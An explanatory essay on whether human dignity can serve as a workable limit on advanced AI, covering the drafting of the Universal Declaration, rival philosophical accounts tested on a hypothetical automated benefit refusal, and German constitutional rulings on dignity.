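# Can human dignity serve as a workable principle for limiting advanced AI?

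## What is human dignity, and what would make it workable as a limit on AI?

On a very common view, human dignity is the worth that every person has simply by being human, and that others must respect. The idea is old in religion and philosophy but fairly new in law. In *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, the legal scholar McCrudden (2008) finds it in a few constitutions from 1917 onwards, starting with Mexico's. After 1945 it spread much faster, appearing in the United Nations Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the West German constitution of 1949 and most human rights treaties since. Later conventions on medicine and biology also include it, as do recent laws on artificial intelligence.

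Many limits on AI can be justified without appealing to dignity. Safety law, for example, can deal with self-driving cars that run people over. A harder case is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in the roles that gave them influence. This can happen without anyone seizing power, and each replacement, whether in the economy, the state or culture, may look sensible at the time. Anyone who objects to this process on grounds of dignity has to explain how it wrongs people and who must prevent it.

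### How the word entered international law

Jan Smuts, the South African general who wrote much of the UN Charter's preamble, referred in his draft to "the sanctity and ultimate value of human personality". The word "dignity" appeared only after a committee discussion, and McCrudden could not find out who had proposed it. The Charter of June 1945 reaffirms faith in "the dignity and worth of the human person" but does not explain the phrase.

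The drafting of the Universal Declaration is better documented. In early 1947, John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer who directed the human rights division of the UN's staff, took on the first draft for the new Commission on Human Rights, led by Eleanor Roosevelt. He compiled forty-eight articles from existing laws and proposals, aiming to include "every conceivable right" that the drafting committee might want to discuss (Glendon 2001, *Diaries of a Forgotten Framer*). A working group then asked the French delegate, René Cassin, to turn the list into a declaration. He was asked on Friday 13 June and handed in a text on the Monday, according to Hobbins (1989), *Rene Cassin and the Daughter of Time*. Most of the content was Humphrey's, but Cassin added a preamble and, as in a continental legal code, an opening block of general principles to guide the reading of the rest. The first principle was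 that all men are members of one family, are free and "possess equal dignity and rights".

Humphrey's draft referred to dignity, although McCrudden writes that it did not and that Cassin introduced the word. The United Nations' *Drafting Committee on an International Bill of Rights, 1st session* (1947) reproduces both drafts. Humphrey's uses the word in its preamble and again in Article 8, where slavery and compulsory labour are "inconsistent with the dignity of man". The slavery sentence is already in the handwritten manuscript that Hobbins transcribed. Cassin moved dignity from Article 8, where it was the reason for one prohibition, to Article 1, where it belongs equally to everybody and comes before any right on the list.

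Martens, in *The Appeal of Dignity*, goes further and argues that dignity was the unstated reason for the rights throughout Humphrey's draft. But Martens also reports that Humphrey himself said the draft had no philosophy behind it, which is hard to reconcile with this argument. McCrudden, citing Humphrey's memoir, notes that Humphrey thought the reference to dignity added nothing to his draft and that making it Article 1 was mere rhetoric. Roosevelt disagreed, and when the South African delegate questioned the word, she replied that it was there "to explain why human beings have rights to begin with".

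Delegates from the UN's 58 member states argued over that explanation for days in Paris in the autumn of 1948. *The Concept of 'Human Dignity' in the Post-War Human Rights Debates* (Kivistö, 2012) uses the minutes to trace their arguments. C.T. Te Water of South Africa denied that the world's peoples shared a common standard of dignity, since religion and custom shaped each people's idea of it. Jamil Baroody of Saudi Arabia said the words "dignity and rights" were too ambiguous because they meant different things in different countries. Alexei Pavlov of the Soviet Union objected to the claim that people are *born* equal, arguing that equality of rights came from the state's social structure and laws, not from birth. Brazil wanted the article to add that God had created human beings in his image. P.C. Chang of China thought a universal text should raise no theological questions, and wanted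 even the phrase "by nature" struck out. He suggested that believers could still find God in the opening words, and that everyone else could accept them too.

The final text includes neither the image of God nor "by nature." It also replaces Cassin's "men" with "human beings," a change that Columbia University's *Article 1* credits to the Commission on the Status of Women under Bodil Begtrup. The article opens: "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights."

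One of the French delegates defended the silence about origins by citing Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher whose own politics rested on dignity. Maritain contributed to an effort by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to find common intellectual ground. According to The UNESCO Courier (2018), the agency surveyed thinkers and public figures around the world in 1947 and 1948 about the philosophical foundations of human rights. Maritain advised negotiators to settle which practices to require or forbid and leave the reasons open. They could all prohibit torture, for example, without agreeing on why it is wrong.

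According to McCrudden, the drafters largely followed Maritain's advice and used dignity where the lack of a theory would have been embarrassing. He writes, "Everyone could agree that human dignity was central, but not why or how." The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 10 December 1948 with no votes against. Glendon lists eight abstentions: the six members of the Soviet bloc, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

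Maritain's method suited 1948 because the drafters were already familiar with the practices at issue, such as slavery and torture. For a new technology, nobody yet has a list of such practices, so people use the principle of dignity to draw one up. The reasons the drafters left open then matter, because a delegate who traces dignity to human reason and one who traces it to God may disagree about a case that neither foresaw.

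### One concept and its rival conceptions

The word is not empty, all the same. Across the history and the legal texts McCrudden finds a minimum core of three claims, which he takes from the legal scholar Gerald Neuman:

1. Every human being has an intrinsic worth, merely by being human.
2. Others must recognise and respect that worth, and some kinds of treatment are incompatible with it.
3. The state exists for the sake of the individual human being, and not the reverse.

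McCrudden calls the last of these the limited-state claim. It is the newest part of the core and was added by the human rights texts. The core excludes doctrines of racial inferiority, aristocratic rank, and the kind of nationalism in which the individual counts only as a part of the nation. These all once had wide support, so the core is less thin than it may look.

Beyond the core, people share the concept of dignity but hold rival conceptions of it. Two people can agree that taxes should be fair, for instance, but have different conceptions of fairness, with one favoring the same rate for everybody and the other a higher rate for the rich. With dignity, people disagree about every part of the core: what the worth consists in, which treatment offends against it, and what the state owes anyone beyond not treating them as existing for its benefit. McCrudden's main finding is that courts,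 too, have little common understanding of what dignity requires.

Some of the confusion comes from an older meaning. In Rome, *dignitas* mostly meant the standing that came with an office or rank, and international law long used "dignity" similarly for sovereign states and their ambassadors. This is status dignity, a standing that others can raise, lower or deny. Intrinsic dignity is a worth that people cannot lose, whatever they do or suffer. Cicero occasionally used the word in something like this intrinsic sense when he contrasted human beings with cattle. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius drew a practical rule from it, that an army must let its enemies be buried because war does not deprive them of their human nature.

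The difference between intrinsic and status dignity affects what can count as a violation. Someone who says that poverty robs people of their dignity means either that poor people lose status dignity or that others fail to respect the intrinsic worth poor people still fully have. Gradual disempowerment could likewise greatly lower people's standing without reducing their intrinsic worth, so anyone who objects to it on grounds of intrinsic dignity has to identify an act or omission that shows disrespect. Someone who argues from status dignity can point to the loss of standing itself, but must also explain why people were entitled to the standing they had before.

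Lawyers also distinguish dignity as a right from dignity as a principle behind other rights. A Cuban proposal of 1946 would have given every human being a right to "respect for his dignity as a human being", and a person could in theory have gone to court on those words alone. The two UN human rights covenants of 1966 instead state that all human rights derive from the inherent dignity of the person. As a principle, dignity helps judges interpret other rights, such as privacy or education, but a claimant must base the case on one of those rights. Some national legal systems treat dignity as a right and others treat it as a principle, and a few of those that recognise the right rank it above all others.

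### Five tests of workability

Whether dignity can limit AI depends partly on what a limit is expected to do. The five tests below are this reference's own and do not come from any treaty or court. The examples are deliberately simple.

| Test | Question | A rule that passes | A rule that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | Do competent people who apply it agree? | "Nobody may own another person." Judges anywhere would void the sale of a slave. | "Technology must honour humanity." One judge bans robot carers and another orders a hospital to buy them. |
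| Added content | Does it forbid something that autonomy, equality or safety does not? | A ban on leaving enemy dead to scavengers, who can no longer choose anything or come to harm. | A ban on treating patients without their consent, which autonomy already forbids. |
| Priority | Does it withstand trade-offs? | A ban on torture that holds even when a confession might save lives. | A ban on automated sentencing that lapses when the courts fall behind. |
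| Reach | Does it cover the harm in question? | Against gradual disempowerment: a duty to keep elected people in charge of public spending. | Against gradual disempowerment: a ban on humiliating workers, when employers politely stop hiring them. |
| Enforceability | Can someone invoke it against someone? | A prisoner's right to sue the state over conditions in its jails. | A preamble that praises human worth and places no duty on anyone. |

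The worries behind the tests predate them. Humphrey's complaint was about added content, while Te Water and Baroody doubted that dignity was determinate. The second objection is more serious, but Baroody's point would defeat dignity only if people disagreed about the central cases as well as the borderline ones. Judges also disagree about borderline cases of torture, and the ban survives because they agree about the central ones.

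Dignity can seem to have absolute priority and still give way to other aims almost at once, as it does in both Humphrey's and Cassin's drafts. Humphrey's Article 8 declared slavery inconsistent with human dignity, but then let courts impose involuntary servitude as a punishment. Cassin's version dropped that exception but allowed public authorities to require work from people by law "for the common interest".

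The Declaration's drafters worried about enforceability from the start, and the drafting committee spent a whole meeting on it at its first session, in June 1947. Members suggested petitions by individuals, an international court of human rights and the expulsion of persistent offenders from the UN, but the committee approved none of them. Some thought that a declaration would at least have moral weight. Its legal standing has since risen. De Baets (2026) reports that most experts now count the Declaration as part of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states through their settled practice. But this law primarily binds states, so a person who loses influence through many private decisions to buy software would still have to find somebody to hold responsible.

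A principle can fail one test and still be useful. A legislature can take guidance from an idea that nobody could sue on, but an idea that does not cover the harm is useless against it. Passing one test can also make another harder to pass. If dignity forbids only slavery and torture, nearly everyone agrees about it and very little overrides it. But liberty and bodily safety already rule out slavery and torture, and those practices do not have much to do with gradual disempowerment. A broader principle that forbids any serious loss of human influence would cover disempowerment, but two competent judges would soon disagree about whether an automated tax office violates it.

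## What do philosophers think dignity consists in?

Philosophers disagree about what gives people their worth, and therefore about which acts violate it. A minor bureaucratic case illustrates the disagreement better than torture or slavery, which every account condemns.

Suppose that Nora, who has arthritis, applies for a disability benefit that the law reserves for people who cannot walk fifty metres without help. On most days she can, as her doctor confirms. In the form's box for additional remarks, Nora describes her bad days. An automated system processes the form, the doctor's report and her remarks, and refuses the benefit. A careful official applying the same law would also have refused, but no official has read the file. Has anyone violated Nora's dignity?

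### Worth beyond price

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant divides valuable things into those with a price, which an equivalent can replace, and those with a dignity, which nothing can replace. He argues that human beings have dignity because they are capable of morality. They can ask whether the rule behind an action could hold as a law for everyone, and bind themselves by the answer. Kant calls this capacity autonomy and attributes it to every rational being, so his argument does not confine dignity to humans.

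His test of violation is the formula of humanity, which tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Merely" matters here, since passengers use bus drivers as a means every day and do them no wrong. Kant's example of a wrong is a man who borrows money on a promise that he knows he will not keep. The lender cannot share the borrower's end, because the plan works only while the lender is in the dark. (German judges later built their object formula on a similar thought.)

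The agency's treatment of Nora passes this test easily. Its end is to pay the benefit to those who meet the conditions, she applied under those conditions, and nobody deceived her. It makes no difference that no official read her application. Kant lists "skill and industry in labor" among the things with a market price, so an agency that replaces a clerk's reading with a program's is replacing one thing that has a market price with another. He thinks the good will of someone who keeps promises or helps others on principle has no substitute. But the agency owes Nora the right decision, whatever its staff feel about her.

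A Kantian might still object to some automated rules. If dignity lies in making the moral law as well as obeying it, Nora must be able to see herself as a possible author of the rules she lives under. She can do that with a fifty-metre rule that a parliament debated and passed, but hardly with a criterion that the system inferred from past decisions and that nobody can state.

### The image of God

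The religious account is much older. Genesis says that God made human beings in his own image, and *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration by the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, sets out what follows from this. On this account, God gives people their dignity, so nobody earns it, and it doesn't depend on using one's reason. An unconscious patient has as much dignity as anyone else, and so, in the Church's view, does an unborn child.

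The Dicastery thinks that much confusion about dignity comes from running different senses together, and it separates four:

- **Ontological dignity** belongs to people simply because they exist and God wills, creates and loves them. This is intrinsic dignity.
- **Moral dignity** depends on how people use their freedom. Those who commit atrocities can lose it, though they keep their ontological dignity.
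- **Social dignity** depends on living conditions. To call extreme poverty undignified is to judge the conditions and not the poor.
- **Existential dignity** concerns how people experience their lives. Illness, addiction or a violent home can make a life feel undignified, and some people who lack nothing essential still struggle to find peace or hope.

The refusal cannot affect Nora's ontological dignity. Her arthritis may affect her existential dignity whatever the agency does. The agency can affect her social dignity, depending on whether she can live decently without the money. If she can, it is hard to find a violation in any of the four senses, whether a person or software handled the file. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith also holds that people owe one another respect and love, but benefits offices have not usually offered love, with or without software.

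### A high rank for everyone

In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2009) treats dignity as a high rank that, in modern times, everyone has come to hold. Following the philosopher Gregory Vlastos, he compares modern societies to a caste society with only one, very high caste. Waldron thinks the idea of worth beyond price is important but should not be called dignity. Kant's German word for it, *Würde*, is closer to "worth", and people respond to worth by treasuring or protecting it, whereas they respond to a rank by deferring to whoever holds it.

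A London case of 1606 illustrates the idea. Officers stopped the Countess of Rutland in her coach over a debt of a thousand pounds and locked her up for about a week, until she paid. The Star Chamber, a royal court, ruled that they had broken the law, partly because of her dignity and partly because a countess presumably had land that the creditor could go after instead. Creditors could have commoners jailed. Today everyone has the countess's protection from arrest for debt.

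Hearings have a similar history. High-ranking people could once expect a court to take their word seriously, while courts in ancient Athens took slaves' evidence under torture. Waldron argues that everyone now has a claim to a hearing, because applying a rule to a human being differs from deciding "what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house". A person has a view about how the rule fits her case, and the tribunal must consider that view and answer it with reasons.

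Nora has such a view and wrote it in the box. Her rank entitles her to a hearing whether or not it would change the result, so even a correct refusal can wrong her. The agency might reply that the system took her remarks into account. Whether she was wronged then depends on whether processing someone's words counts as attending to their point of view, or whether only a being with a point of view can do that. Waldron was lecturing on courts in 2009 and had no reason to settle the matter. He is also thinking mainly of trials, and an appeal before a real tribunal would probably satisfy him even if nobody had read the original form.

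The political philosopher Rosen (2009), in *Replies to Jeremy Waldron*, sees nothing incoherent in everybody's being an aristocrat, though he quotes a Gilbert and Sullivan joke to the effect that a rank everyone holds is no rank at all. He doubts that the idea settles much, because a good deal of aristocratic treatment consisted of other people's submission, which not everyone can receive. Waldron concedes that some privileges diminish when more people hold them. A nobleman's right to be consulted on affairs of state, for example, becomes one vote among tens of millions. Waldron insists that this vote is still "not a little thing", which implies that people could lose dignity, as he understands it, if they lost their political influence.

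### Standing to make claims

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall also treats dignity as a kind of standing, but one that people use directly on one another. If a man is standing on your foot, you could point out that pain is bad and that he can end yours, or you could demand that he move. In making that demand, you presuppose that you have authority over how he treats you and that he has to answer to you. For Darwall, dignity consists in this authority, which all persons have over each other. He keeps the Kantian phrase about a worth without price, but Waldron thinks it is "just decoration" because Darwall's account depends entirely on the demands.

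Darwall's account differs sharply from the view that people have dignity because they are made in the image of God. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith describes dignity as "neither claimed nor deserved", whereas Darwall thinks people exercise their dignity by making claims. His account therefore makes it harder to explain why infants, and adults who cannot make claims, have dignity.

Leaving Nora's file unread does not by itself deny her standing, but a problem arises if she objects. A system can produce a good reply, but it cannot answer for the refusal in Darwall's sense, at least on the usual view that today's software cannot be blamed. If an official has to explain the decision to her and correct any mistakes, her standing is intact. Otherwise, nobody answers to her for the refusal.

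### What a dignified life requires

Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) argues that human dignity is that of a needy and sociable animal and not just of a reasoner, so a person with a severe cognitive disability has it in full. On this view, a society fails to respect dignity if it leaves people below a threshold in any of ten central capabilities, which are things people are really able to do and be. They include bodily health, practical reason, play, friendship and other ties to people, and control over one's environment, including taking part in politics.

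On this account, whether the refusal was legally correct matters much less, because the law itself may be at fault. If Nora cannot leave the house on her bad days and cannot pay for help without the benefit, she may fall below the threshold. In that case, even a legally correct refusal would fail to respect her dignity, whether or not an official read her file. But if she gets by well enough without the benefit, a system that decides in minutes instead of months might even improve claimants' capabilities.

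Avishai Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, starts from humiliation rather than from human worth. *The Decent Society* (1996) defines a decent society as one whose institutions do not humiliate people. Humiliating people means giving them a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. Because the reason has to be sound, hurt feelings alone do not prove humiliation, and a person can be humiliated without feeling hurt. Humiliation can also be unintentional. It is not obvious that Nora has a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured. Human officials can humiliate claimants by, for example, asking how they get out of the bath and visibly doubting the answer, and an automated form could spare her that.

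### Six verdicts on one refusal

Each verdict rests on a premise that a small change in the story can upset.

| Account | Does the refusal violate Nora's dignity? | A change that would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | No. She could share the agency's end. | The letter falsely states that an official considered her case. |
| Image of God | No, if she can live decently without the money. | She can no longer afford food or heating. |
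| Waldron | Yes. Nobody has attended to her point of view. | A tribunal hears her and gives reasons before the refusal is final. |
| Darwall | Not yet. | She objects, and nobody has to answer to her. |
| Nussbaum | No, if she stays above the threshold. | Without help that she cannot afford, she cannot leave home. |
| Margalit | Probably not. | Benefit claimants get a machine while everyone else gets an official. |

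Waldron's account is the only one on which the unread file itself counts against the agency. People who feel the problem is that nobody read the file are therefore relying on a particular claim about hearings. They need to defend that claim, because a general appeal to dignity doesn't establish it.

The agency could satisfy all six accounts at once, although they differ even when everyone agrees on the facts, which seems bad for determinacy. It could write honest letters, give claimants a human tribunal that must answer them, treat everyone alike, and make sure that nobody it refuses ends up destitute or housebound. Rival theories of dignity are less of a practical problem when people can comply with all of them than when one theory forbids what another requires.

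### How can anyone violate an inviolable worth?

If people cannot lose their intrinsic dignity, it is odd to accuse anyone of violating it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of the concept's best-known critics, regards this as a contradiction. Jeremy Bentham had mocked "liberty" in the same way, because defenders of natural rights held that all men are born free and then complained that many were born slaves.

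Waldron answers both of them with a legal example. A man may be legally free but still in chains, perhaps because his captors ignored his emancipation. When we call him free, we are stating his status, and when we call for his release, we are demanding that others honour it. Similarly, a thief who takes a bicycle does not take ownership of it. If he did, the original owner would have nothing to complain about.

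The usual reply is that the wrong is treating people as if they lacked dignity. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, accept this as the charitable reading of the claim that AI threatens human dignity. An autonomous weapon, for example, cannot reduce a soldier's intrinsic worth, though whoever uses it may ignore that worth. They find it easier to see how AI could damage status dignity, which people can lose, but they want critics to specify the harm.

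The reply works, but it leaves two things unexplained. First, we can't tell whether someone treated Nora as if she lacked dignity unless we know how to treat people who have it, and the six accounts differ on that. Second, "as if" suggests an attitude, and the software that refused her may not have one. A critic can point instead to the managers who decided that nobody had to read the files, or argue, with Margalit, that treatment can humiliate people whatever anyone intended. Blaming managers is harder when an arrangement grew out of many separate decisions and no single body chose it.

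### Does dignity only name other values?

Schopenhauer, in *The Essays Of Arthur Schopenhauer*, complained that "the dignity of man" had become the favourite version of Kant's principle in the universities, although he had already exposed its absurdity. He had argued in his treatise on the foundation of morality that to value something is to compare it with something else, from somebody's point of view. An absolute worth that allows no comparison is therefore as meaningless as a highest number. Schopenhauer suspected that moralists liked the phrase "the dignity of man" because it flattered their readers and hid the lack of a foundation for morality.

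This is a much bigger problem for Kant's definition than for the others, because Waldron's rank and Darwall's authority are not amounts of value, just as a judge's authority in a courtroom is not. A Kantian can also reply that it makes sense for parents who refuse to sell a child to reject the idea that the child has a price, which is different from setting a very high one.

Rosen is suspicious of dignity for a different reason. For centuries, the word implied nothing about equality. Thomas Aquinas defined dignity as a thing's goodness on its own account, and Francis Bacon wrote of the dignity of learning. In 1659 Bossuet, a preacher at the court of Louis XIV, praised the "eminent dignity" of the poor without wishing to raise their social position. In 1880 Pope Leo XIII taught that a wife must obey her husband, but that her obedience should lack neither honour nor dignity. Even in 1990, the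 Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam gave women equal dignity but, as Rosen notes, conspicuously not equal rights.

According to this history, the drafters of 1948 and 1949 joined equal rights to the idea of dignity, which did not already contain them. Rosen regards the result as a precious compromise that proved too narrow. It still covers democratic rights and basic social equality, but not abortion or assisted suicide, where one side wants to protect rational choice and the other denies that choice can ever override the value of a human life.

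That could suggest that the rights supply all the substance and dignity is only, in Rosen's phrase, "rhetorical wrapping paper". Rueda and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that in debates about AI, "dignity" often stands in for equality, autonomy, non-discrimination or the avoidance of harm, and that people would do better to name the one they mean.

Rosen thinks dignity adds something to a list of rights. It would add nothing if people respected dignity only by observing those rights, as drivers respect a speed limit by keeping to it. But people can also treat one another respectfully. Insults, contempt and degradation are failures to do so, and they express the view that the victim counts for less than a human being. Most societies mark the difference between people and animals through clothing, table manners, privacy and funeral rites, and forcing people to break these codes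 degrades them.

Rosen accepts that dignity in this sense cannot be the foundation of all human rights. Torture, for example, would be wrong even if the torturer showed no contempt, because it hurts. He also accepts that indignity is not always the gravest harm. The worst thing the Nazis did to the Jews was to murder them, not to humiliate them in cattle trucks. But he thinks the humiliation also mattered because people seem to find extreme violence easier once they have symbolically denied their victims' humanity.

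Of the five tests, Rosen's account passes the one for added content by greatly narrowing what dignity covers. For example, an employer who courteously replaces the whole staff with software expresses no contempt for anyone, so the account does not rule this out.

Waldron's answer concedes less. The jurist John Austin held that a legal status is just shorthand for a bundle of rights and duties, which is the sceptics' charge in another form. Waldron replies that a status has a purpose, which explains why those rights and duties belong together and can justify new ones. For instance, the law makes special rules for children because they need care, and the same reason supports a new rule if a new danger appears. If dignity is a status of this kind, legislators can appeal to it when they design rights to protect people from technologies nobody foresaw in 1948. They would still have to agree on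 what the high rank includes, and Waldron's examples from courtrooms and prisons answer only part of that question.

### Where the accounts agree

None of the six accounts makes dignity depend on being useful. Kant says skill has a price rather than dignity, and Vlastos puts everyone in a single caste, the opposite of ranking people by merit. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith denies that others grant people dignity for their gifts or qualities. If a machine does Nora's job better than she can, she has the same claim to respect as before.

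Despite their different grounds, the six also agree that this worth places obligations on other people, so they share the first two claims of McCrudden's minimum core. The limited-state claim follows less directly, since Leo XIII spoke of dignity while describing society as one body in which some members are nobler than others.

Finally, they agree that an agency can wrong someone even when its decision is correct. Suppose the agency had correctly told Nora in its letter that she did not qualify, but had added that people like her were not worth an official's time. On all six accounts, it would have wronged her.

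## How have courts turned dignity into enforceable rules?

Courts have defined dignity most precisely in Germany. Article 1 of its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, begins "Human dignity shall be inviolable" and obliges "all state authority" to respect and protect it (English text from the legal database Legislationline). The drafters had the Nazi state's denial of fundamental rights in mind, as Bittner notes in *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World*.

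The Basic Law's dignity clause is unusually strong because it allows no exceptions. A law that violates dignity is unconstitutional whatever good it does, whereas parliament may limit most other rights by statute, even the right to life, if it has a good enough reason and goes no further than it needs to. Parliament can amend most of the Basic Law with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, but Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the principle of dignity.

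In 1998 Germany's parliament amended the constitution to let the police bug suspects' homes. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in *1 BvR 2378/98; 1 BvR 1084/99* (2004), but only by reading it to exclude the core of private life, such as a suspect's intimate conversations with a spouse. If the police pick up such a conversation, they must stop listening and destroy the recording, however serious the crime. The Federal Constitutional Court (2004) thought that dignity might also rule out purely automatic recording, because someone must be able to stop it. Talk about a specific crime falls outside the core, though, and the judges set the boundary partly by how far a matter affects other people. So although the core's protection is absolute, the judges do some of the weighing it forbids when they decide what the core covers.

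### The object formula

Judges still need a way to recognise a violation. In 1956 the German law professor Günter Dürig proposed what is now known as the object formula. Under this formula, someone violates human dignity by degrading an actual person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The phrase "replaceable quantity" recalls Kant's contrast between price and dignity. The court mostly uses the part about objects and says that the state must not treat anyone as its mere object.

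The Federal Constitutional Court soon became wary of the formula. In 1970, by five votes to three, it upheld a law that let the state tap people's telephones without ever telling them or letting them challenge it in court. The majority warned that the formula can only indicate the direction in which to look for violations, because people are often mere objects of circumstances, of social developments and of the law, which they must obey whatever their interests. For a violation, the majority required treatment that called a person's standing as a subject into question and expressed contempt for human worth. In 2004 the court repeated that the formula "has its limits", since a criminal investigation makes the suspect its object without necessarily violating anyone's dignity.

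The remark about social developments makes the formula harder to use against gradual disempowerment. It implies that being subject to changes one cannot influence is an ordinary part of living in a society and does not by itself violate dignity.

### The hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man seized a small plane, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank unless he got a telephone call to the United States. He got the call and landed. The German parliament responded to this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 by passing the Aviation Security Act, which took effect in January 2005. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if the minister was satisfied that someone meant to use it to kill people and that nothing else would stop the attack. The air force first had to try to warn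 the aircraft and turn it away.

Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the law, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). Because they flew often, the judges let them bring the case without waiting for the air force to fire on a plane they were in.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the power void on two grounds. The first was the federal division of powers, because the Basic Law did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons inside Germany to deal with a disaster. The second was the right to life, read together with dignity.

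The argument from dignity starts from the fact that the passengers and crew are trapped and no longer control what happens to them. The hijackers are already treating them as objects. If the state shoots down the plane, it does the same, because it kills them as a means of saving others and decides by itself whether they live. This denies them the worth they have for their own sake. The judges added that the state violates their claim to respect, since nobody can take away dignity itself.

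Defenders of the law argued that people who board a plane consent to the risk of being shot down, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". They also argued that the passengers are doomed anyway. The judges replied that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that nobody on the ground can be sure how little that is. A pilots' association had told the court that interceptor crews see very little of what happens inside another aircraft, even in ideal weather, so the minister would be acting on a suspicion. The hijackers might not intend a crash, or the passengers might still do something that makes shooting unnecessary.

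Some lawyers had argued that people on a hijacked plane become part of the weapon. The judges thought these lawyers were openly stating the law's flaw, which was that it treated human beings as parts of a thing. The judges did not decide whether citizens may have to give their lives to save the state from destruction, because a hijacker who flies into a tower does not threaten the state's existence.

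The hardest argument for the judges to answer was that the people on the ground also have dignity, which Article 1 requires the state to protect as well as respect. The judges replied that the authorities have wide discretion over how they protect people but may use only constitutional means, which exclude killing innocent passengers. The duty to respect dignity therefore limits what the state may do to protect it. This priority matters well beyond aviation, because a minister can know exactly what a duty not to kill forbids, while a duty to protect usually leaves open what to do.

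Shooting down an aircraft does not violate human dignity if only the attackers are on board, or nobody is. Holding attackers responsible for an attack they freely chose to launch treats them as subjects, and they can save themselves at any time by turning round. The judges would have upheld a law allowing the air force to shoot in these cases if the federal parliament had the power to pass one.

### Does the reasoning support the result?

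The rule is about as definite as a rule based on dignity can be. A minister can apply it in the few minutes available, and the answer is the same however many people on the ground are at risk. The reasoning behind it is weaker. Kant's borrower needs the lender he deceives, but a minister who shoots down a full plane does not need the passengers, since the shot would protect the people below just as well if none were aboard. The state can fairly be said to sacrifice the passengers, but it is a stretch to say that it uses them. The judges' stronger objection was that parliament had authorised in advance the killing of innocent people and declared it lawful. They expressly did not decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime.

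In *Kant, Nietzsche and the Moral Prohibition*, Sorgner rejects both the rule and the reasoning behind it. The rule forbids the air force to fire on the plane even if it seems to be heading for a nuclear power station. Sorgner thinks German law should change its ban on treating a person solely as a means.

The law professor Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, mostly welcomed the judgment. He doubted that the law could have worked, since the air force would need about half an hour to reach a plane that could cross Germany in an hour. But he pointed out that the judges did not need to rule on dignity, because the ground about military weapons was enough to void the law. Parliament could have removed that obstacle by amending the constitution, but it cannot amend away the protection of dignity. The dignity ruling has also proved more durable. In 2012 the full court relaxed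 its view of military weapons in catastrophes but left the passengers' protection unchanged.

Lepsius also worries more generally that dignity has become a flexible concept with rigid outcomes. Judges have wide discretion to decide whether a case involves dignity, but no discretion over the outcome once they find that the state has violated it. He would keep dignity as a last resort, and he observes that the court cites it rather often. He also thinks the judges gave up the close link between dignity and biological life that they had made in their 1975 abortion judgment, and either lacked the courage to say so or did not notice.

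Wolfgang Zeidler, a former president of the court, had a similar complaint. The casebook extract *Life Imprisonment Case* reports his view that the judges assume an "order of values" behind the constitution without substantiating it, and that whoever controls the meaning of that order controls the constitution. This criticism applies less to the aircraft judgment than to most, because the judges explained at each step why the passengers' position differed from the attackers'. But they did not prove their starting point.

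### A real chance of release

The court had used the object formula to limit punishment as early as 1977. A regional court was trying a Berlin police officer who, according to the prosecution, had sold drugs and then shot a customer who threatened to report him. The penalty for such a murder was life imprisonment, and the regional court doubted that the state could impose it. It relied on research into the damage that long imprisonment does to the personality. Much of that research went back to a 1912 study.

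The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 21 June 1977* upheld life sentences for murder on the condition that prisoners have a real chance of regaining freedom at some point. Experts disagreed about whether long imprisonment damaged prisoners. One had examined more than a hundred prisoners after about twenty years in prison and found that their personalities were typically unharmed, while a prison director reported damage to every part of a prisoner's inner life. The judges did not think such evidence could settle the matter, and their condition did not depend on proof of psychological harm. They reasoned that a state strikes at the core of human dignity if it takes away all hope of freedom, however much the prisoner may change.

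Before the Federal Constitutional Court's 1977 judgment, German states had already pardoned 702 of the 1,915 people sentenced to life since 1945, usually after fifteen to twenty-five years. But the authorities often granted or refused pardons without giving reasons, and no court could review their decisions. The Federal Constitutional Court held that pardons were not enough and that a statute must set out when and how prisoners can be released. Parliament then passed a rule, in force since 1 May 1982, that the court itself describes as shaped by the judgment. It allows a court to order release after fifteen years, unless the gravity of the prisoner's guilt requires longer.

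Prisoners have a right to a chance of release, but some will never get out. In its *Order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that the state may keep holding someone who remains dangerous, as long as the chance of release stays realistic. Prisoners do not lose that chance because of the nature of their crime. In 1986 the court let stand a refusal to release a former SS man in his late eighties who had sent fifty people to the gas chambers, but said that his age and state of mind would have to count for much more the next time he applied.

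The German judges wrote in 1977 that any assessment of what dignity requires rests on current knowledge and has no permanent validity. They expected punishments to keep getting milder, as they had in the past. A rule can evidently be precise enough to enforce even when the people who made it expect to revise it. The European Court of Human Rights later drew on the German reasoning in *Vinter v United Kingdom* (2013), when it held that English prisoners serving whole-life sentences must have some prospect of release and a review that could lead to it.

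### The birch, the slap and the gallows

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment." The Convention's original text does not mention dignity, so the judges in Strasbourg introduced the idea to explain what makes treatment degrading.

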